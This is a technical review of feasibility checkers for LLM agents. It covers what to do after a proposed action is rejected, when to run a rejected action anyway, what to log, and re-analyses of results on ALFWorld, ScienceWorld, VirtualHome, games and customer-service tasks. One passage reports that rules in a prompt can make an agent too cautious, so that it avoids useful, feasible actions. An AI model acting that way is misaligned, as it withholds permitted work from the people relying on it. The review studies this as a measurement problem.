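The agent can **ask a person** for help. JevAct comes closest to this when it instructs the agent to reply to the user. *Think Before You Act* lists handing uncertain decisions to a person as future work. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user when the same suspicion keeps recurring, because the instruction itself may be ambiguous. Someone who can see the real state could also recognise a faulty rule. This option is unavailable in benchmarks such as ALFWorld, which have no person to ask.

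| Fallback | Can it get past a faulty rule? | Can it help an agent that has misread the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the last rejected action | Yes, if that action is the right one | Only through the environment's reply |
| Run a new action unchecked | Yes, if the agent proposes the right one | Sometimes |
| End the task | No | No |
| Choose from legal actions | Only if the list includes the blocked action | Yes |
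| Look again | Only if a missing or outdated fact caused the rejection | Yes |
| Make a new plan | Only if another route exists | Yes |
| Ask a person | Yes | Yes |

### The chance that a rejected action was feasible

Whether to run a rejected action depends partly on q, the chance that it was feasible after all. This is the share of rejections that are wrong, or the chance of a false rejection divided by the chance of any rejection. With s as the checker's overall acceptance rate, that is

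q = (1 − t)p / (1 − s).

For OntoGuard's error rates and p = 0.7, q is about 27%.

If t = 1, q is zero, and running a rejected action can only produce a refusal. Wen and colleagues' rules blocked no executed action in their logs, so on that evidence their fallback, as the text describes it, would never succeed. It would help only if the rules make mistakes that the logs didn't reveal. For ALFWorld, the statistical bounds on the false rejection rate ranged from 0.5% to 2.3%. Combined with the earlier estimates of p = 0.737 and f = 0.375, they give a q of 2% to 9%.

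The value of q can differ greatly between rules, which an average doesn't show. In Althoubi's test of shell commands, q was zero for the exact checks on program names and syntax. But if 90% of an agent's commands were valid, about 66% of the commands rejected only by the option check would be valid. When several proposals have been rejected, it therefore makes sense to consider the one that broke the least reliable rule, which may not be the most recent proposal.

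Steps that reach the attempt limit also differ from ordinary rejections. Suppose 15 steps reach the limit, ten because the agent has misread the state and proposes only infeasible actions, and five because a faulty rule keeps blocking the right action. The final proposal is then feasible in five of the 15 cases, or 33%, whatever q is for rejections in general. A developer should therefore estimate q directly from steps that reach the limit. An agent that keeps proposing the same command after a clear explanation may have met a faulty rule, while different commands that break different rules suggest that it has misread the state.

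### When to run it anyway

Let B be the benefit of running the action if it is feasible, and C the cost if the environment refuses it. Both are relative to the best other fallback. Running the action is worthwhile if

qB > (1 − q)C.

At q = 27%, B has to be more than about 2.7 times C.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of WALL-E for grid-based tasks in which a rejected action uses no step, but an invalid action that gets past the checker uses one. If the only alternative is to end the task, the agent loses nothing more by using a step on an invalid action, so it should run the action whenever q is above zero.

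The comparison is closer if the agent could look around instead. Suppose that, compared with looking around, running a feasible action would raise the chance of finishing by 30 percentage points, while running one that the environment refuses would lower it by 5. The agent should then run the action if q, the probability that it is feasible, is above 5/35, or about 14%. It should therefore run the action when q is 27% but look around first when q is 2%.

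A wasted step does more harm when few steps remain. Jeong and colleagues tested agents under tight budgets, where one mistake can make the goal unreachable. There, C can be as large as the value of completing the task.

Suppose a chess program loses the game if it plays an illegal move. The checker has rejected the model's preferred move, which would give a 60% chance of winning if legal. The program can instead choose a move from a generated list and have a 50% chance of winning. Playing the rejected move would gain 10 percentage points if it is legal (B) and lose 50 if it is not (C), so the probability that it is legal (q) would have to exceed 83% to justify playing it. If q is 27%, the rejected move gives only a 16% chance of winning, so the program should choose from the list.

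If there is no list of legal moves, and failing to move loses the game just as an illegal move does, the program should play the rejected move. Ending the episode, as OntoGuard does, would amount to resigning. If the contest rules give only a small penalty for the first illegal move and a loss for the second, the program can risk testing the checker once by playing a rejected move.

When an action has irreversible effects, the greater danger is that the environment carries it out. In Sokoban, the player can push a box against a wall but can't pull it away, so a legal push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jeong and colleagues call an action viable if the agent still has some chance of reaching the goal after it. With ReAct, GPT-4.1-mini planned a non-viable action in about 51% of the states they tested.

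A feasibility check would allow every legal push. It would also allow some code edits that corrupt a file. Althoubi found that when the lines of a file had shifted by one, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed without corrupting the file. Where a developer can choose the format of an action, quoting the text is safer because a mistaken edit is rejected.

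The decision rule therefore needs another term. If a feasible action has probability h of causing harm H, and otherwise brings benefit B, running it is worthwhile only if

q[(1 − h)B − hH] > (1 − q)C.

Suppose B is 1, H is 20 and h is 10%. The term in square brackets is then 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so running the action is a bad choice at any q. A higher q makes it worse because the environment is more likely to carry out the action.

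Actions that change data need a separate check of their consequences. If that check is inconclusive, the system should gather more evidence or ask someone, and otherwise not run the action. BlackSwan's fallback can instead run such an action after the evidence has counted against it.

A tool can carry out an action but then return an error or time out, so an agent that tries again may make the same payment twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies this problem and proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists and retries only if it doesn't.

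### What to log

Each step that reaches the limit is a useful test of the rules, provided that the log contains enough to reconstruct it:

- the raw observations and the state record at the time of the check
- every proposal in order, with the rule that rejected it, the facts that the rule used and the message the agent received
- the fallback, the action that ran and the environment's reply
- the number of times the same rule had already rejected the same action in that run

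If the environment executes a rejected action, the checker was wrong. The developer should compare the record with the raw text before changing the rule, because the parsing code may have caused the mistake. Until then, the rule can warn the agent instead of blocking the action. Wen and colleagues' filter can later replay the successful action along with the original log to reject any new rule with the same fault.

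If the environment refuses the action, the rule was probably right and the agent failed to use the feedback. These cases can be used to identify which messages need rewriting, and as new examples of refused actions for learning rules.

When the system ends the task or chooses a different action, it never runs the rejected proposals, so the developer doesn't learn whether they would have worked. In ALFWorld, where the world changes only when the agent acts, a developer can find out by repeating the executed commands in a fresh copy of the task and then trying a rejected proposal. Each proposal needs its own copy because a successful action changes the state. Outside a simulator, someone may have to review the rejected proposals by hand, starting with the rules that most often bring the agent to the retry limit.

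## Measured effects on success, invalid actions and cost

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a learned feasibility checker, comparing four versions of their agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Their full system combines the checker with stage guidance, which retrieves plans from past successes, divides the task into stages such as finding an egg and putting it in the microwave, and shows the agent example actions for its current stage. Every version used GPT-4o and could take up to 50 steps.

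Removing the checker from the full system lowered the success rate from 94.78% to 85.82% and raised the invalid action rate from 11.81% to 26.33%. The intervals in the table below come from Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions. The last column is the invalid action rate multiplied by the average number of steps.

| Version | Tasks completed (of 134) | 95% interval | Invalid action rate | Average steps | Refusals per task |
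|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 103 (76.87%) | 69–83% | 16.73% | 22.57 | 3.8 |
| Stage guidance only | 115 (85.82%) | 79–91% | 26.33% | 20.49 | 5.4 |
| Checker only | 121 (90.30%) | 84–94% | 12.98% | 20.30 | 2.6 |
| Both | 127 (94.78%) | 90–97% | 11.81% | 14.60 | 1.7 |

Without the checker, the system solved 12 fewer tasks. All versions attempted the same tasks, but the paper reports only totals, so the version without the checker may have solved some tasks that the full system failed. The evidence for the checker is weakest if the two versions failed completely different tasks. In that case, the full system solved 19 tasks that the other version failed, and failed seven that the other version solved. If the checker made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though each version was run only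 once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The checker lowered the plain agent's invalid action rate by less than four points, from 16.73% to 12.98%. The headline drop of more than 14 points appears only in agents with stage guidance, which by itself raised refusals from 3.8 to 5.4 per task. One possible cause of this increase is that the planner's prompt excludes opening and closing from the stages. An agent whose plan goes straight from reaching the microwave to putting the egg inside may not open the door first. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

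The full system also completed more tasks than the plain agent in WebShop (51 of 100, versus 32) and TextCraft (94 of 100, versus 62). Neither environment had an ablation, so it isn't clear how much the checker contributed. In the same comparison, WALL-E 2.0, which also uses learned rules, completed 34 tasks in WebShop and 66 in TextCraft, only slightly more than the plain agent.

### Why fewer refusals did not bring more success

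Stage guidance increased both refusals and successes in ALFWorld. A second experiment separated the two measures in the other direction. On 50 of the tasks, Wen and colleagues kept the stage guidance and varied where they put the feasibility rules:

| Where the rules were | Tasks completed (of 50) | 95% interval | Invalid action rate | Average steps | Refusals per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
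| Nowhere | 44 (88%) | 76–94% | 21.63% | 20.90 | 4.5 |
| In the prompt | 42 (84%) | 71–92% | 12.11% | 18.16 | 2.2 |
| In the checker | 47 (94%) | 84–98% | 11.00% | 16.18 | 1.8 |
| In both | 46 (92%) | 81–97% | 4.66% | 16.32 | 0.8 |

The version with the fewest invalid actions did not complete the most tasks, but the four versions differ by at most five completed tasks, too few to rank them by success. Even if only five tasks changed result and all of them favoured the checker, chance alone would produce a 5–0 split in either direction about 6% of the time.

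The last reduction in refusals was unlikely to raise success much. An average run took about 16 of the 50 available steps, so avoiding one refused action would rarely determine whether the agent finished. It didn't shorten the runs either. With rules in both places, the agent spent about 15.6 steps per task on actions that ALFWorld executed, compared with 14.4 when the rules were only in the checker.

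Wen and colleagues suggest that rules in a prompt can make the agent too cautious. An agent given a list of ways to fail may avoid useful actions as well as infeasible ones, and the log doesn't include actions it never proposed. The invalid action rate doesn't measure this problem, because an agent that walks back and forth between two cupboards makes only valid moves and has a rate of zero.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent can complete tool-use tasks despite making invalid calls. The study replayed each agent's calls and recorded the first invalid one, such as a call that used an outdated record number or skipped a required step. With GPT-5.4, an agent that followed an unchecked plan completed 94% of 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Therefore, at least about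 89% of the runs with an invalid call must still have completed the task.

In another version, a language model checked the plan before the agent began. The share of runs without an invalid call rose to 94%, but the agent completed no more tasks than before. The check could still be worthwhile where each invalid call costs money or triggers a request for human help.

An agent can complete more ALFWorld tasks without choosing feasible actions more often. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) used 128 runs to compare two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The better agent completed 122 runs and the other 114, although the better one met actions' preconditions slightly less often. Its advantage was in searching, where it returned to places it had already visited in 18.9% of cases, compared with 31.5% for the other agent.

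### OntoGuard on ScienceWorld

Liu and colleagues report a much larger gain on ScienceWorld. OntoGuard averaged 89.6 out of 100 across 30 task types, while ReAct averaged 36.4, both using GPT-4. The closest competitor, DGAP, which uses a trained model to guide the choice of actions, averaged 85.9.

Most of the lead over ReAct doesn't come from the rules. Averaging the scores in the paper's ablation gives:

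| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full OntoGuard | 89.6 |
| Without physical rules | 85.0 |
| Without ordering rules | 84.0 |
| Without either | 78.7 |
| ReAct | 36.4 |

The rules account for about 11 points of the 53-point lead. The other 42 points remain when both sets of rules are off, so they must come from another difference between the agents or from the way the researchers ran them.

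ReAct's score also conflicts with a later test in the same paper, so the two results can't come from the same ReAct set-up. On a task about boiling, ReAct scored 3.5 points in the main results but succeeded in 69.7% of runs in the later test. A successful run scores 100, so its average score in the later test was at least 69.7.

The main results and the ablation use the best of three runs, which favours agents whose results vary between runs. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each task in a single run, it would complete 94% of the tasks at least once in three independent runs. The later test is more informative because it averages three runs. On its four types of task, OntoGuard succeeded in 85.8% of runs, DGAP in 82.6% and ReAct in 56.8%.

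When OntoGuard used only ConceptNet's general knowledge and no expert demonstrations, it still avoided most execution errors, but its success rate fell almost to ReAct's. Average scores fell most on long tasks, by 23.5 points on the boiling task and 20.3 on a genetics task.

In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent with the checker but no stage guidance completed 18 more tasks than the plain agent. A likely reason is that many ALFWorld failures involve repeated refusals, while a ScienceWorld agent can fail by carrying out feasible actions in the wrong order.

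Strict rules can also lower scores. Removing OntoGuard's ordering rules raised the score on four of the 30 task types: creating a circuit, testing the conductivity of an unknown material, finding a plant and identifying the longest-lived animal. Removing its physical rules raised the score on the same four. On the circuit task, OntoGuard scored 88.9 with all its rules and 95.2 with none. The rules may have blocked valid solutions, but the scores are best-of-three, so small differences on single tasks are unreliable.

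### OntoGuard on VirtualHome, and its token cost

In VirtualHome, the household simulator, Liu and colleagues used 60 tasks in each of three settings. The table gives the share of runs without an execution error, followed by the share that reached the goal:

| Agent | Familiar settings | New scenes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.3% / 82.3% | 38.7% / 32.3% | 49.7% / 49.0% |
| SwiftSage | 90.7% / 84.3% | 63.0% / 56.3% | 78.3% / 68.0% |
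| DGAP | 93.3% / 88.0% | 71.7% / 62.7% | 73.7% / 72.2% |
| OntoGuard | 94.8% / 89.5% | 74.2% / 64.5% | 76.2% / 74.5% |

OntoGuard had the highest success rate in every setting, but its lead over DGAP was only 1.5 to 2.3 points, about the size of the reported variation between runs. On new tasks, SwiftSage, which combines a fast learned policy with slower reasoning by an LLM, had more error-free runs but fewer successes. Liu and colleagues did not run a test without the rules in VirtualHome, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rules in that environment.

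In ScienceWorld, OntoGuard used an average of 2,185 tokens per action, 11% more than ReAct's 1,971. SwiftSage used 757. If each re-sample uses as many tokens as a first proposal and prompt lengths are otherwise equal, the extra 11% accounts for only about one re-sample every nine actions. At the false-rejection rate in OntoGuard's accuracy test, false rejections alone would require about one re-sample every five or six actions. The prompts may therefore differ in length, or the agent may meet fewer false rejections in normal use than in the accuracy test.

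Tokens per action also don't show how many tokens a task takes. An agent that uses 11% more tokens per action but takes 20% fewer actions uses about 11% fewer tokens overall.

### AutoHarness in games

A player can lose a game by making an illegal move, so a legality check can help more in games than in ALFWorld. Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash with a checker play 40 matches of each of 16 two-player games. Against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, it won 56.3% of matches, lost 38.2%, and came out ahead in nine of the 16 games. Against the same Flash model without a checker, it won 64.8% of matches and came out ahead in 12 games.

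In 16 single-player games, with 20 matches each, the checker raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.707 without a checker. The gain varied widely between games:

| Game | Legal moves without checker | Reward without checker | Reward with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PegJump | 68.0% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| RushHour | 82.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| FifteenPuzzle | 84.7% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
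| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 |
| LightsOut | 100% | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Secretary | 100% | 0.550 | 0.650 |

PegJump and RushHour, the two games in which Flash had made the most illegal moves, account for two-thirds of the net gain. In FifteenPuzzle and Minesweeper, the checker removed most or all of the illegal moves, but reward rose only slightly, since the model also has to play well to solve a puzzle.

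The last three rows show how much reward varied for other reasons. Flash made no illegal moves in LightsOut or Secretary, so preventing them can't explain why its reward rose by 0.10 to 0.11 there. In Bandit, its reward fell by 0.19, a larger change than in either of the other two.

Code that chose every move itself did even better, averaging 0.870 at almost no running cost. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning averaged 0.844, and Lou and colleagues spent about $640 on their GPT-5.2 experiments.

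### JevAct in customer service

JevAct's retry loop checks actions against policy and checks whether the task is complete. In the Telecom tests, it mainly stops agents from giving up too early, which a feasibility checker would allow.

All eight agents improved on the 114 Telecom tasks. *Think Before You Act* ran each task three times, and the table converts the percentages for four agents into task counts:

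| Agent | Completed in all three runs | Completed in at least one run | Proposals sent back per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 → 20 | 52 → 95 | 1.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 → 92 | 83 → 114 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66 → 93 | 104 → 112 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 → 94 | 113 → 114 | 0.10 |

On the 50 Airline tasks, where the checks mainly concern policy, the number of tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two. Most changes were between one and five tasks. On BFCL, which has no written policy, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose for all nine agents, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the share completed in at least one run fell for five of them.

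Even the Telecom gains depend on which model plays the customer. The main experiment used GPT-4.1 for this role. With gpt-oss-120b instead, *Think Before You Act* found no gain. The rate of success in all three runs changed by −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to +4.4.

With Opus 4.6 as the agent, replacing the 27B judge with a 9B version also raised the number of tasks completed in all three runs from 92 to 111, even though the two judges made the same decision in 97% of 609 recorded hand-offs. The smaller judge was no more accurate on those hand-offs, so better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

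### Do stronger models still need a checker?

Most tests of feasibility checkers used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Evidence about newer models is mostly indirect, but it suggests that checkers help them less than they helped older models where the rules are simple.

The clearest comparison comes from Lou and colleagues' 16 single-player games. GPT-5.2 made only legal moves in eight of them without reasoning and in 14 with high reasoning, while Flash with a checker did so in nine. A checker would have rejected almost no moves in those 14 games. In PegJump, however, 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were still illegal with high reasoning.

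The plan check that Rezaeian and colleagues tested also helped the strongest model least. On BFCL, it raised the share of runs without an invalid call by 83 percentage points for Llama-4 Maverick, 61 for GPT-4.1 and 47 for GPT-5.4. The baseline agent followed an unchecked plan, so some of each gain may come from removing faults that the plan introduced.

Training can reduce invalid actions without a larger model. Both reinforcement-learning agents in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* satisfied the preconditions of nearly all their actions. Other trained agents still choose many invalid actions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of training agents on a stronger model's actions, reports that 11.8% of turns in its ALFWorld evaluation contained a well-formed but inadmissible action, even though the prompt listed every admissible action.

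Small general-purpose models also leave room for a checker to raise success rates. In *GraphACM* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B completed 81% of ALFWorld tasks and averaged 22 steps, while GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% and averaged 33. In Lai and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rates on ALFWorld were already so high that a checker could add at most six percentage points.

In harder environments, even the best models still fail some tasks, though often for reasons other than invalid actions. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested models that can process images on 157 planning tasks involving household chores, navigation and science. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%, Claude Fable 63.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 48.4%. The reported failures include placing an object on the wrong part of a fixture and stopping before the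 goal was met, both of which a feasibility check would allow.

Wang and colleagues' GroundAct results suggest that models have progressed more on some feasibility constraints than on others. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, completed 84.5% of tasks in which it had to notice that an object was too heavy for one agent, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The difference was much smaller on tasks that required a tool, where R1 completed 85.8% and V3 completed 82.3%.

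In JevAct's Telecom results, the gain did not fall steadily as agents improved. Opus 4.6 gained 47 tasks in three-run success, while the weaker GPT-4.1 gained seven and the stronger Opus 5.5 gained nine. GPT-4.1 could often use the feedback once but not reliably, and Opus 5.5 had fewer failures left to fix. A feasibility checker may likewise help most when an agent makes many avoidable mistakes but can act on the correction.

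Whatever benefit remains has to outweigh the false rejections, which make up a larger share of all rejections as agents improve.

### What a fair test should record

The invalid action rate counts only actions that reach the environment, so it leaves out proposals that the checker blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them infeasible. A checker blocks 15 of the 20, and the agent replaces each with a feasible one. The invalid action rate falls from 20% to 5%, but about 17% of the agent's proposals (20 of 115) were infeasible. The lower rate shows that the checker works, but the proposal rate is also needed to show how often the agent still depends on it.

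The test should also count feasible actions that the checker blocks. Althoubi uses a similar pair of measures: the share of all actions that a checker correctly admits, and the share of admitted actions that silently do something wrong. A checker that blocks everything scores perfectly on the second measure but zero on the first.

Failed ALFWorld runs often continue to the step limit, so an agent that fails less often has a shorter average run even if it solves tasks no faster. If every failed run in Wen and colleagues' main experiment took 50 steps, successful runs averaged about 12.6 steps with the checker and 15.6 without it. This three-step difference is about half the difference between the overall averages. Comparing only the tasks that both agents solve avoids this problem, but the share of runs that reach the limit is also worth reporting.

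**Where errors start and whether the agent recovers.** Rezaeian and colleagues record where the first invalid call occurs and how often a run succeeds after an invalid call. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* also counts exact repeats of failed actions and how often the action after a violation is admissible. These measures distinguish an agent that makes and corrects five different mistakes from one that repeats the same mistake five times.

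ALFWorld's limit of 50 steps doesn't include re-samples, so an agent with a checker can call the model more often. The earlier estimates for Wen and colleagues' checker (p = 0.737, t = 1 and f = 0.375) imply that it would reject about 16% of proposals. That adds roughly three proposals to an average run of 14.6 steps, for a total of 17.5, compared with 20.5 without a checker. The checker probably saves calls overall, but a measured count would be better than this estimate. The work of collecting logs and writing rules should be counted separately, since a developer does it once per environment.

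The fairest comparison gives each agent the same total number of model calls or tokens and lets the unchecked agent use its share for extra steps. Wen and colleagues' main comparison didn't fully equalise budgets even among the unchecked agents, because ADaPT, which splits a task into subtasks, could take 50 ALFWorld steps on each subtask with no overall limit.

A test would need about 580 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement if the success rate rose from 95% to 98%. ALFWorld's standard test of unfamiliar rooms has 134. Running both versions on the same tasks and reporting each task's result would reduce the number needed. Reports of repeated runs also need to state how many runs must succeed for a task to count, because GPT-4.1's gain on Telecom was 43 tasks when at least one of three runs had to succeed and seven when all three did.

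*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) found that a fixed search order can solve ALFWorld using only one observed fact about each place where an object might be. The list of admissible actions given to trained agents supplies that fact. The released agents tested in the paper mostly ignored reports that an action had failed, a serious weakness in a system that relies on rejection messages. A test of a retry loop should therefore record how often the first proposal after a rejection fixes the problem described in the message.
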